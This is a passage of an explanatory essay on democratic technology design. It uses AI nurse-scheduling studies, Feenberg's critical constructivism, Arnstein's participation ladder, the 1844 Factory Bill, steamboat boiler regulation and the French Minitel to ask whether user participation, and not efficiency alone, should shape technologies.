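# Democratic technology design: should user participation, rather than efficiency alone, shape AI tools?

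## What does it mean to let users shape a technology?

Democratic technology design is the idea that the people who live with a technology should help decide what it does and how it works. Engineers and managers make most of these decisions today, and they often justify them in terms of efficiency. The idea comes partly from the philosophy of technology and partly from participatory design, a tradition that began in the Scandinavian labour movement. More recently, it has become part of the debate over who should control artificial intelligence. Participation here means taking part in decisions about a technology, not just using it or supplying it with data.

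Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to schedule its nurses' shifts, including who works nights and who has Sunday off each month. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli et al., 2025) describes how hospitals do this now. A nurse leader may write the schedule by hand, which is slow and leaves room for favouritism. Nurses may draw it up among themselves, which gives them autonomy but leads to quarrels over unpopular shifts. Or software may apply fixed rules, which is quick but handles last-minute absences poorly. AI is attractive because it can weigh far more preferences and constraints at once than a person with a spreadsheet.

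### Where the choices arise

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind, which scheduled 156 nurses at a 671-bed hospital in New Taipei City, Taiwan, in the second half of 2023. Its core is an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule with the best score. Every schedule must put enough staff on each shift, give no nurse more than five shifts in a row, and never place a day shift straight after a night shift. Many schedules meet these rules, so somebody has to decide what makes one better than another.

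The choice of goal affected the results. The default score gave a weight of 30% to spreading the work equally, 25% to granting nurses' requests, 20% to a good mix of experience on each shift, 15% to labour rules and 10% to operational efficiency, meaning neither too few nor too many nurses on duty. The researchers then reran the same months with efficiency at 30% and the first two goals at 20% each. The unevenness of workloads (their standard deviation divided by their mean) rose from 0.09 to 0.15, and the share of requests granted fell from about 85% to 75%. But junior nurses' share of the worst shifts stayed close to their share of the workforce under every set of weights.

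The data involve choices too. The Taiwanese system gives each nurse a fatigue score, in which long runs of shifts count for 30% and weekend work for 10%. A nurse with small children might have reversed those weights. Participants in Swiss focus groups said that ordinary schedules overlook mentoring and supervision, and that an AI system should count them (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*).

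Somebody must also choose how to test the system. Shia and colleagues judged theirs mainly by scheduling hours, errors and satisfaction. They did not measure medication errors or patients' falls, so a system could in principle have passed their tests while doing badly on outcomes that matter to patients. Somebody must also decide who may overrule the schedule. The Swiss nurses wanted a human to keep that power, because software misses emotional and personal circumstances. Before any of this, somebody must decide whether to buy the system at all, or to keep the old roster and spend the money on another nurse.

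In Taiwan, four nurse managers and two specialists in clinical computing agreed on the weights. That is probably more workplace consultation than usual. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary design process for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products. Designers spot an opportunity, try out ideas on existing data, perhaps show a version to a few users, and then test it live by counting clicks or purchases. Users take part mainly as test subjects, and they can give feedback only on what the designers choose to measure. A hospital that buys a finished product gets involved even later, after the vendor has already made many of the design choices.

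"Affected people" means everyone whose life a system changes, whether or not they operate it. Besides the nurses, this includes patients, nurses' families and agency staff, whom the Taiwanese study left out.

### What efficiency measures

Efficiency is the ratio of desired output to the inputs that are counted. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* explains that raising efficiency in health care means getting more from the same resources, or the same from fewer. Economists call this productive efficiency and distinguish it from allocative efficiency, which *Definition and understanding of "efficiency" in healthcare provision research* describes as producing the mix of outputs that most benefits society, or the company.

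The Taiwanese figures show how the ratio works. A department's monthly schedule took 32 hours to make by hand and 6 hours with the system, so the output per hour of work rose more than fivefold. One can count more inputs. Each of the 156 nurses spent an hour in training, but eight departments saving 26 hours apiece recover that time within the first month. (Building the software would be a further input.)

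Designers have good reasons to rely on this ratio. It is measurable, so two systems can compete on it and an outsider can check the result. *Level of technical efficiency and associated factors among health centers* links the growing interest in such measurement to demands for public accountability as well as rising costs. Using the ratio also curbs waste. No health organisation strives to be inefficient, as *Efficiency in health care* points out, because inefficiency means that the same staff and equipment could have produced more. In a hospital short of nurses, inefficiency means patients get less care.

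Efficiency gains need not come at workers' expense. In Taiwan the managers got their time back, nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, and breaches of the rest rules fell from 8.4 per schedule to 0.7. Junior nurses had worked 42% of the night shifts under the manual system; afterwards they worked 27%, which matched their share of the workforce. The researchers compared this one hospital only with its own previous six months, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

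Someone has to decide what to count in the efficiency ratio. Renggli and colleagues worked out a week's schedule for 33 nurses on a training ward, guaranteeing each nurse at least four working days. Some shifts had as many as 20 people, though the minimum for a morning was eight. The researchers then cut the guaranteed days from four to two and got what they call a more efficient schedule. It is more efficient for the ward, but a nurse who depends on the income from her hours might judge efficiency differently.

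### Three views of technology

Whether anyone should care who sets those terms depends on what one thinks a technology is. In a lecture titled *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) sorted the main positions by whether they hold that technology carries values of its own and whether they hold that people can control where it goes.

The most familiar view is that technology is a neutral tool people use for their own purposes, as in the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." Feenberg calls this instrumentalism and thinks most people hold it without reflection. At first sight it fits the scheduling system fairly well, because the same software produces a different roster when the weights are changed. If instrumentalists are right, nurses might reasonably want a voice in the hospital's goals, but they can leave the design to engineers.

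Others see technology as a force that follows its own logic. The optimists, whom Feenberg calls determinists, hold that growing knowledge of nature serves basic human needs and that society adapts to each advance. The pessimists, whom he calls substantivists, include the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology turns everything, including people, into raw material. Feenberg's test case is Japan, whose nineteenth-century government imported Western machines to serve Eastern values, but the machines then seemed to undermine those values. A hospital manager who believes that every hospital will soon schedule by AI, whatever nurses think of it, is thinking like a determinist. On the view that technology follows its own logic, user participation can help people adjust to a technology but can do little to change how it develops.

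Feenberg himself sees technology as a product of social choices. He agrees with the instrumentalists that people can steer it, and with the substantivists that it carries values, but he traces those values to particular designs rather than to technology as such. He compares efficiency to a picture frame, which every picture in a museum has but which is not why any of them is there. Weapons and medicines can both be efficient, so efficiency does not explain why a society develops one or the other. On this view, the hospital's fatigue formula and override rules already favour one way of working over another, and a nurse cannot undo that by using the system cleverly. Feenberg calls his theory critical constructivism, and he uses the term "technical code" for values that technical standards have fixed in place so that they look like necessities.

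Soviet factories ended up with much the same management from above as capitalist ones, despite a quite different social system. This is awkward for the view that societies choose their technologies, and Feenberg addresses it in *Critical Constructivism*. He answers that the Soviets imported Western machines and methods, which already had social choices built into them. He admits that this only moves the question back to the first capitalist factories. To explain those, he argues from history that owners favoured machines that took skill out of the work because these made labour cheaper and easier to control. Each such choice was rational by the standards of a competitive market, and also biased by them. Readers who doubt that history will find determinism harder to dismiss than Feenberg does.

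Andrew Feenberg uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make technical choices without answering to the people who bear the consequences, and he wants to limit it democratically. But he concedes that elections between rival designs would make little sense, because the public is not informed or involved enough.

### From operating a tool to sharing a decision

A nurse who opens the scheduling app to look up her shifts is using a tool. When she enters the days she wants off, she supplies data. This may well change her own schedule, but not the rule that weighs her requests against her colleagues'. If the hospital asks her opinion of the rule and then decides alone, it has consulted her. She shares the decision only when the hospital cannot settle the rule without her or a representative who answers to her and her colleagues.

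The classic account of these differences comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power they give to people who have little. The bottom two rungs are manipulation, such as a seat on a rubber-stamp committee, and therapy, in which officials try to cure the participants instead of solving the problem. She counts neither as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism because people hear and speak but those in power keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

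Arnstein's criticism of consultation still applies. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. But most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible, and Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. A hospital repeats the mistake when it asks nurses which shifts they prefer without telling them that the weights can be adjusted. Consultation still works sometimes. In Denver, planners wanted to teach residents to avoid overpriced local shops. The residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

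Placation gives people some influence but lets others outvote them. The Taiwanese scheduling system has a thirteen-member oversight committee with eight nursing managers and one elected nurse, which would put it at about this rung. In Philadelphia, residents won a partnership. They held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and had more than $20,000 a month for their organisation, including its own staff. The committee had to settle its differences with them before any plan could go to the city council. Residents won these terms by threatening to protest against the city's grant application. Arnstein found significant power-sharing in only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities, and in all but one of those it followed angry demands from citizens.

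Arnstein knew that her ladder was crude, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and real life might need 150 rungs. She also listed objections to citizen control that she took seriously, including that it costs more, is less efficient, conflicts with professional standards and can give opportunists an opening. The ladder ranks power and gives little information about results. Nurses who write their own roster stand near the top, but according to Gerlach and colleagues, this arrangement can leave unpopular shifts unfilled.

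### Three meanings of "democratizing AI"

The phrase "democratizing AI", which technology companies use freely, is ambiguous in the same way. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin distinguishes three senses of it.

Wider access means that more people can use AI. Microsoft had this in mind when it promised to bring AI out of the ivory tower. Access can do a great deal of good. Lin gives the example of a Google system that screens for diabetic eye disease in India, where eye doctors are scarce. Access can also spread a fault, as when many American hospitals used an algorithm that allotted less care to Black patients. A vendor could sell its scheduler cheaply to every nursing home in the country even if no nurse had a say in its design.

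Wider development means that more people take part in making AI. One route is technical, as when Meta shared a large language model with outside researchers in 2022. Lin doubts that this changes much if everyone builds on the same few models and datasets. The other route is participatory design, in which people without technical training discuss what a system should be for and whose interests it should serve. Lin finds this more promising but says that some companies lack the time or the will to do it properly.

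Public control means that people govern AI democratically, through legislation, direct participation or panels of randomly chosen citizens who study and deliberate on a question. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratizing AI effectively requires such control, above all for decisions that affect society as a whole. But industry can capture regulators, majorities can ignore minorities, and a company can treat a citizens' panel as a source of free advice.

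Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, add a fourth sense, sharing AI's profits, and warn against confusing democratisation with accessibility. They would prefer to reserve the word "democratisation" for public control. Lin accepts all the senses, provided that speakers make clear which one they mean, and calls it "democracy washing" when people use the label so loosely that nobody examines what is behind it.

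## Why might efficiency alone not settle how a technology is designed?

Andrew Feenberg rejects the idea that there was a single best way to do a job and that the engineers found it, which people usually assume when they defend a design as the efficient one. He gives his reasons most directly in his 1992 essay *Democratic Rationalization*.

Feenberg's title replies to Max Weber, the German sociologist who called the spread of calculation and control through social life "rationalization." Weber expected it to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. If he was right, democratic rationalization is a contradiction in terms, because complex technical systems need managers who give orders and workers who carry them out. Feenberg argues that this hierarchy is specific to the technologies Western societies happened to develop, and that another course of development might have needed less of it.

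### Two assumptions behind determinism

Feenberg finds two separate theses in technological determinism. The first is that each technology develops along a single track, from less to more advanced forms. The second is that society must adapt to whatever its technology requires. A hospital manager might hold only the second, believing that a scheduling system can be built in many ways but that the wards must adapt to whichever one the hospital buys.

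Feenberg accepts that technologies improve but denies that they had to improve in the order they did. He argues instead for underdetermination, the claim that technical criteria leave more than one workable design, so people with an interest in the outcome make the final choice. He adds that the problem itself often changes while people are working on it, a point he considers more conclusive but harder to grasp. French telephone subscribers, for example, turned the Minitel, a home terminal meant for looking up information, into a way of chatting with strangers. Until the problem is settled, engineers cannot determine which solution is most efficient.

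An economist might reply that some workable designs are better than others, and that one will usually come out best if people list everything they care about and say how much each item matters. The Taiwanese hospital's optimiser worked this way, but the managers had to supply the weights. Underdetermination is most plausible as a claim about technical criteria such as strength, speed and cost, which do not by themselves determine how an engineer should rank safety against speed. The economist's reply does not refute this claim, but the claim is fairly modest. Somebody must still set priorities to complete the specification, and those priorities may be reasonable.

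### The bicycle

Feenberg takes his example of a branching path from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied the early bicycle in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Sportsmen rode a bicycle with a very high front wheel. The pedals turned that wheel directly, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster but also made the rider more likely to fall. Other people wanted transport, and two wheels of equal size gave them a safer but less exciting machine. Both designs were in use for years. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" for this stage, when different groups understand the same object differently.

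According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the modern form of the bicycle took nineteen years to settle. By the end, people took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres for granted. Women and elderly men had objected to the danger of the high wheel, which low wheels with air tyres addressed. Dunlop had offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but vibration did not trouble racing cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. *The Social Construction*, a set of UMSL lecture notes, explains that the racers accepted it because it was faster.

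The case shows that "the most efficient bicycle" had no single meaning while people disagreed about what a bicycle was for. It is weaker evidence that the outcome could have been different. Once low-wheeled machines with air tyres were both safer and faster, even racers had little reason to keep the high wheel, so a determinist can say that technical merit won in the end. Feenberg replies that the safety bicycle looks like the natural winner partly because it received all the later improvements. That may be so, but better materials would not have brought the rider of a high-wheeler closer to the ground.

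The bicycle is also a politically easy case, since a woman who disliked the high wheel could choose not to buy one. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later review of this approach, reports the common criticism that Pinch and Bijker's original version largely overlooks differences in power between the groups. Feenberg wants to account for these differences, so his other cases concern people who could not simply choose another product.

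### Child labour and the Factory Bill of 1844

Feenberg uses the British debate over the Factory Bill of 1844 to argue against the thesis that society must adapt to its technology. Lord Ashley, the leading campaigner for regulation, wanted shorter working hours. As Feenberg tells it, the factory owners treated child labor as an "imperative" of their machines, though they had built those machines with children in mind. They predicted poverty, unemployment and lost trade if more expensive adults replaced the children. Parliament regulated anyway, and these predictions did not come true. Children went to school and grew up to be more skilled workers, and engineers soon designed machines for workers with those skills.

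Feenberg presents Sir James Graham as the factory owners' spokesman, but Graham was the Home Secretary, and the bill under debate was his own. It already cut the children's day from eight hours to six and a half. In Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, the official report, Graham tells the Commons that the question is not whether children should stop working in factories. He and Ashley disagreed mainly about whether women and young people over thirteen should work twelve hours a day or ten.

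Graham and his allies did argue from economic necessity, using figures. Graham cited a factory inspector's estimate that a ten-hour day would cost a mill £1,530 a year and lower wages by 25%. Another member, Thomas Milner Gibson, read out a calculation by the economist Nassau Senior. Senior imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital that ran for eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, and produced goods worth £115,000 a year, so that each half-hour contributed £5,000. In his calculation, the first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next paid for wear on the building and machines, and the last two produced the £10,000 profit, which would disappear if Parliament cut the day by an hour.

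Senior's calculation holds only if nothing changes except the hours. A mill that runs for less time also buys less cotton, and its owner can run the machines faster, as Graham expected owners to do. He told the House that the Factory Act of 1833 had greatly stimulated the improvement of machinery, and he feared that another cut in hours would make each remaining hour more exhausting. Graham opposed the ten-hour day, yet his remarks support Feenberg's view that technology can adapt to a social demand. They also suggest that workers might bear part of the burden of adapting, and Feenberg accepts that regulation came with more intense work.

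There was already some evidence against the predictions of ruin. When Graham introduced the bill, a member named Hindley reminded the House that people had predicted the same disaster in 1833. By his figures, recorded in Hansard's *Employment of Children in Factories*, annual cotton exports had since risen from 66 million to 158 million pounds in weight. Exports might have grown faster without the Act, but the industry had survived it.

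Feenberg is wrong that the regulators expelled children from the factory. Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* notes that the 1844 Act lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. The Act also shortened the children's hours and gave them three hours of school a day. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, children under thirteen fell from 13.4% of textile workers in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838 and 4.6% in 1850, then rose to 10.4% in 1869.

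The law may partly explain the steep fall after 1835, because inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after the 1835 factory census, as Clark Nardinelli (1980) notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*. But Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, finds that the share of children in cotton mills had already fallen significantly before any effective legislation. Early mills relied on children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, and that changed as a generation of experienced adults grew up. Nardinelli himself concludes, as quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek in its *Quotation of the Day* (2023), that new technology reduced the demand for child labour in the long run and rising incomes reduced the supply. On this account, technology made the reform economically feasible rather than adapting to it afterwards.

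Technology and regulation may have influenced each other. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2024) models how a technological change can lead unskilled workers to support a ban on child labour, for instance by raising skilled workers' wages. In the model, support for the ban grows once it is in place, and nobody lifts it. This resembles Feenberg's observation that people soon stop missing what an established standard forbids. But the change begins with technology, which is closer to technological determinism than Feenberg would like.

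The case still shows that employers and ministers were wrong to claim that economic necessity ruled out shorter hours. Parliament limited women and children to ten hours a day in 1847, and British industry did not collapse. The case does not show that regulation ended child labour or that workers lost nothing in the adjustment. Feenberg's later work may leave more room for such setbacks. In *No Escape from the Technosystem?*, a review of Feenberg's 2017 book, Susen (2020) reports that Feenberg regards technical progress as irreversible but thinks societies can lose normative progress.

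### How values get into machines

Feenberg draws on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse to explain why factory owners wanted machines that made workers easier to control. Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist thinkers who criticised modern ideas of reason. He objected that Weber's concept of rationalization confuses the control of nature with the control of workers. Every society tries to control nature, but controlling workers becomes all-important only under the wage system. A farmer or independent craftsman had an immediate interest in how much he produced, but wage workers have no such interest in the firm's output because their pay does not rise and fall with its income.

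Machines can then do part of the supervisor's job. An assembly line sets the pace and divides the work into tasks that need little skill. It raises output partly by tightening control, and Weber's concept makes this look like a gain in rationality as such. Feenberg thinks that a cooperative whose workers disciplined themselves would not see the assembly line as progress and would look for other ways to be productive, though he does not describe any. His claim seems too strong, because a moving line also saves time by bringing the work to the worker. A cooperative would presumably like that, even if its members refused to let the line set their pace.

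Feenberg's instrumentalization theory is his more general account of how technical objects come to embody values. It distinguishes two levels of every technical act. At the primary level, people take something out of its surroundings and reduce it to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and strip off its branches and bark. At the secondary level, people fit the result into a social world and give it a meaning. Builders and building regulations determine how thick and wide a board must be, and these requirements make the wood "lumber".

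In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says that the two levels are aspects of a single process. For example, the dimensions of the board guide the logger from the start. Many readers had taken him to mean that engineers do the technical work and society adds its values later, and he calls his choice of terms a mistake. In 2017 he renamed the levels "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization," hoping to end the confusion. He also withdrew an early suggestion that capitalism strips away the social level. His later view is that capitalism replaces many traditional meanings with new ones.

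A nurse-scheduling system fits this account quite well. The software reduces each nurse to a row of data, such as her availability, experience and recent shifts. Employment law, ward customs and somebody's idea of a fair roster have already determined which data to keep. A designer who leaves out school hours has made a social choice, even if every later step is sound engineering. A critic can use this account to locate the values in a design but not to judge whether they are bad, because it applies equally to a rule that protects nurses from working too many nights.

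### Steamboat boilers and the technical code

Feenberg's main example of how values become a technical code is the American steamboat boiler. Boilers often exploded when they were old or when crews pushed them too hard. After a series of deadly accidents, Philadelphia consulted experts in 1816, according to Feenberg, though Invention & Technology's *The Future of an Explosion* dates the inquiry to 1817. In 1837 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, gave Congress a detailed report on safer construction. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and Congress hesitated to interfere with private property. It did not pass an effective law until 1852, and by Feenberg's count 5,000 people died in the meantime.

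The law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell dramatically. Feenberg reasons that no law would have been necessary if technical considerations alone had determined the design. Owners, passengers and politicians disagreed about how safe a boiler should be, and either standard would have produced a "proper" boiler. Engineers later wrote the safer standard into uniform codes, and people came to regard thick walls as part of what a boiler is rather than an optional extra.

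Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested this history against data from the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. They cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Their own figures imply about 770 more on the western rivers from 1849 to 1852, so Feenberg's 5,000 may be too high.

More importantly, the boats were already becoming safer. Explosions per million person-miles fell 90%, from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, before the effective law could have done much. But river traffic grew about fortyfold over the same period, so the public saw more explosions and more deaths. Explosions rose from 4 in 1825, which killed 30 people, to 16 in 1852, which killed 238.

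Langlois and colleagues credit much of the early improvement to small advances by boilermakers and crews. One was the "doctor" pump, which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Earlier pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water could run dangerously low. Ownership also became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to train and supervise their crews.

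The 1852 law nevertheless made a difference. From the earlier trend, the researchers projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap was much smaller, with 0.0037 projected and 0.0022 actual. If the projection is right, the law made travel much safer for passengers in the 1850s, though the same improvement might have come later without it. A weaker federal law of 1838, which gave inspectors no criteria and left boat owners to pay their fees, had no detectable effect. The 1852 law required pressure tests and put the inspectors on the government's payroll.

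Ignorance also caused some of the delay. The Franklin Institute's experimenters had to disprove a popular theory that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Their report appeared in the institute's journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies, and confusion about the causes continued into the 1840s. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists this disagreement among the obstacles to regulation, along with the owners' opposition and doubts about the powers of Congress. Feenberg treats the long wait as a dispute over how much safety people wanted, which is partly right, but people could not choose the right safety standard until they knew why boilers burst.

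The boiler example supports Feenberg's main conclusion about efficiency, which is that it is relative to a technical code. An engineer looks for the most efficient design that the current code permits, and the code also affects which costs people itemise. A thin boiler could count as efficient under the old standard because it was cheap. The new standard made it illegal, and engineers competed to build the cheapest boiler that would pass the test.

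### A scheduling calculation

Which of two work schedules is more efficient can depend on what a hospital counts. Suppose both schedules provide the same care. Under Schedule A, the hospital uses 10,000 paid hours a week and loses 40 nurses a year. Under Schedule B, it uses 10,040 paid hours a week and loses 32 nurses a year. If the hospital counts only paid hours, A is more efficient, because B needs 2,080 more hours a year.

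Schedule B requires 2,080 more hours a year, but it avoids eight departures, and the hospital must recruit and train a replacement for every nurse who leaves. Schedule B breaks even if each replacement takes 260 hours (2,080 ÷ 8).

| Cost of replacing one nurse | Schedule A, total hours a year | Schedule B, total hours a year | Cheaper schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 528,000 | 528,480 | A, by 480 hours |
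| 260 hours | 530,400 | 530,400 | Neither |
| 500 hours | 540,000 | 538,080 | B, by 1,920 hours |

A competent manager who wants to save money will count turnover without needing a theory of democracy, and a manager who ignores it is just bad at the job. Efficiency depends on what people count, but that does not by itself give nurses any claim to take part in the decision, because sometimes better accounting is enough to fix the problem.

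Now suppose that the nurses who stay lose 3,000 more hours of sleep a year under schedule A than under schedule B. Neither total in the table changes, because the hospital does not pay for that sleep. If replacing a nurse takes 200 paid hours, A still uses 480 fewer paid hours than B. But if an hour of lost sleep counted for more than 0.16 of a paid hour, B would be better, since 0.16 × 3,000 = 480. The hospital would not discover this by making its calculation more precise.

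The hospital may indirectly pay for some of the nurses' lost sleep. Tired nurses make mistakes, and if they can easily find another job, the hospital may have to pay more to keep them. If nurses have plenty of good alternatives, wages might reflect most of the burden. Graham made a similar argument in 1844, when he told the Commons that adult workers on piece rates preferred the mills that offered the most work. But an employer can overlook more of the burden when workers can't easily leave, as with a nurse who has a mortgage and only one hospital within driving distance.

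Power matters in Feenberg's argument because competition makes managers attend to the firm's costs, while the people who bear other harms have no direct part in the decision. He does not claim that managers are unusually selfish or irrational. Managers could still survey the nurses about sleep, or a regulator could require them to take it into account, so Feenberg also needs the premise that people in charge tend to overlook harms to others unless those others can press their case. That premise is plausible, but it does not follow from underdetermination.

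### Are the trade-offs real?

An economist can accept most of this and still object that a safety code is a constraint with a price, which is whatever relaxing the rule a little would save. The Swiss scheduling researchers in effect estimated such a price when they relaxed the nurses' guarantee of working days.

Feenberg argues that breaking a boiler code to save money is a crime, not a trade-off, and that a stricter standard changes what counts as a boiler instead of adding an expensive extra. This describes quite well how engineers treat a settled rule, but thicker iron still costs more, even if the accounts don't list it separately.

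Feenberg is more convincing about what the price of regulation leaves out. That price depends on the designs available at the time, so a safety rule may become much cheaper once engineers have had a few years to work with it. The price also leaves out what the protection is worth. To compare that worth with the cost, economists may need to put a money value on an asthma attack or a day of trout fishing, and Feenberg points out how rough those estimates are. He accepts that careful estimates can help people set priorities among policies, but he objects to turning them into a general theory that regulation makes society poorer.

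Feenberg claims that when a new group makes demands on a technology, efficiency may suffer at first, but "usually better designs can be found". In economic exchange, he argues, more of one thing means less of another, whereas a clever design can serve several purposes at once. He calls this "concretization", a term he takes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Feenberg's example in *Critical Constructivism* is the electric car, which meets demands from both environmentalists and commuters.

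Suppose a hospital compares every known work schedule by paid hours and lost sleep. Some schedules are wasteful because another does better on both counts, so replacing them hurts nobody. Once the hospital has discarded those, it can reduce lost sleep further only by paying for more hours. Economists call the remaining schedules the efficient frontier. A new invention can move the frontier, as the air tyre did when it made low-wheeled bicycles both comfortable and fast. But nothing guarantees that such an invention will arrive, or arrive in time for the people who need it.

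The claim makes more sense as an empirical bet, and the word "usually" suggests that Feenberg knows this. The Taiwanese hospital gives it some support, because the new software helped both managers and nurses. Yet nurses still lost out when the researchers gave efficiency more weight. Changing its technology let the hospital avoid some trade-offs, but it then faced others.

Feenberg chose historical cases in which reform succeeded, so they don't show how often it does, and the claim that it usually succeeds is partly a hope. A fair test would also include demands that engineers never managed to meet and mandatory designs that failed. Steamboat reform also included a failure. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts how the Treasury Department introduced a device called the Evans safety guard after the 1852 Act, and the engineers who ran the boilers rebelled against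 it.

Some trade-offs will probably remain under any design. Patients need care overnight, so somebody has to work nights. Better software can spread those shifts more evenly or assign more of them to nurses who mind them less, but it cannot eliminate them.

If such conflicts are real, they undercut some of the optimism in Feenberg's argument. Giving nurses a say may sometimes mean a more expensive schedule, and people who favour participation will have to defend that expense rather than promise that a clever design will remove it. But such conflicts also make it harder to leave the decision to engineers. If one schedule suited everyone best, an engineer who knew what people wanted could choose it alone. When the schedule that saves the hospital money makes nurses lose sleep, engineers can measure each side's loss, but engineering can't determine which loss should count for more.

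## How do users change technologies, and when is the change democratic?

If engineering cannot determine whose loss should count for more, the people who lose under a design have to get others to take their loss into account. When they succeed and the technology changes, Feenberg calls this "democratic rationalization." He keeps Weber's word "rationalization" because he thinks the changed technology is often more efficient when its effects on everyone are counted.

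### How people discover what they want from a technology

People often have no opinion about a technology until it affects them. In the lecture *Agency and Citizenship in a Technological Society*, Feenberg (2011) gives the example of car owners, who had no reason to care about better roads before they bought a car. People who live beside a new freeway discover an interest in clean air when they begin to have trouble breathing. He calls these "participant interests", and they include the interests of people who never chose to be involved with the technology. A nurse who used to swap shifts by asking a friend might discover how much she relied on this only after software takes over the roster.

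Feenberg argues that people can act on their interests to bring about change only if they have knowledge, power and a suitable occasion.

Knowledge is the condition that sceptics doubt most. Feenberg agrees with them that the public shouldn't vote on how to build a bridge. But experts specialise, and the effects of a technology extend beyond any one speciality. Engineers may design a machine that injures the workers who operate it, and the workers will probably notice before anyone consults a doctor. Feenberg calls this "knowledge from below", and it can also include possibilities that the designers missed. The claim is fairly modest, because a worker can know that the machine hurts her wrist without knowing how to redesign it.

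People get the power to change a technology from their place in the system around it. Feenberg's example is a boycott of canned tuna, which began when shoppers learned that fishing nets were also killing dolphins. Most of them had probably never seen a fishing boat, but the industry needed their money, and eventually it changed the nets. Some people have much more of this power than others. Nurses have more than patients in intensive care, for example, because nurses can refuse overtime or resign.

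The occasion for agency is a situation in which there is something to decide. Nobody exercises agency by using the multiplication table, because the answer is not in dispute. A technology's harms may stay in dispute for decades, especially when companies or government agencies resist admitting them. Feenberg says that during those years people have to argue their case and tolerate disagreement, as citizens do in politics. He calls this role "technical citizenship".

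He describes three ways of exercising it. People can start a public controversy, with hearings, lawsuits or boycotts. They can take part in design, or they can use a finished technology in a way its designers did not plan, which he calls "creative appropriation". His favourite example of this is the Minitel.

### Minitel

In 1978 two French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, advised their president to modernise the country by combining computers with telephones. The state telephone company then developed the Minitel terminal and gave it away to telephone subscribers. Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, explains that the official reason was to replace the paper telephone directory. The government also wanted to keep French manufacturers busy and to bring information services into every home. The company delivered the first 4,000 terminals in 1981 and had distributed more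 than five million by 1991.

Subscribers looked up telephone numbers but made little use of the other information. The heaviest users wanted to talk to each other. In an early trial at Vélizy, users took a message system meant for sending comments to the project team and used it for general discussion. In 1982 hackers did something similar with the technical support facility of an information service called Grétel. Its operators resisted feebly, though Feenberg suspects they were pretending, and then made a fortune from the hackers' idea.

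Other companies copied the messaging service, and much of the conversation was sexual. In the summer of 1985, traffic was so heavy that the national data network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging took up 40% of the hours of domestic traffic, although only a minority of subscribers used it. Students also used messaging to coordinate a national strike in 1986, through the service run by the newspaper *Libération*, which quickly received 3,000 messages.

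Like Feenberg, IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* (2017), a history of the network, describes the chat rooms as popular, but it gives business a larger role. Chat companies employed hosts, often young men posing as women, to keep customers online as long as possible. They gave these hosts software for holding several conversations at once, and some companies also used bots to chat with customers. The telephone company collected the charges and usually kept a third of the revenue.

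The state had also left room for what users did. Thierry's *De l'abonné au minitéliste* (2016) credits French telecommunications research with creating new uses and new kinds of consumer as well as the machine itself, partly through a policy of mobilising the public. The state could have closed the chat rooms, since the telecommunications agency had the right to reject private services (Hart, 1988, *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*). This is consistent with Feenberg's claim that the planners had greatly underestimated conversation. But the system's owner profited from the users' success, so Minitel is weak evidence that users can change a design against its owner's wishes.

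A smaller episode in the same history is better evidence. In late 1984 the engineers added a feature that saved the last page each user had visited, so that they could resume an interrupted session. Newspapers, which saw Minitel as a competitor, warned that Big Brother had arrived. Users returned some 3,000 terminals in protest, and the company soon dropped the feature.

### AIDS patients and experimental treatment

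Feenberg compares the Minitel users with AIDS patients in the United States, who campaigned in the late 1980s and early 1990s for access to experimental drugs. The patients had much more at stake, and the experts they challenged had better reasons for the existing rules.

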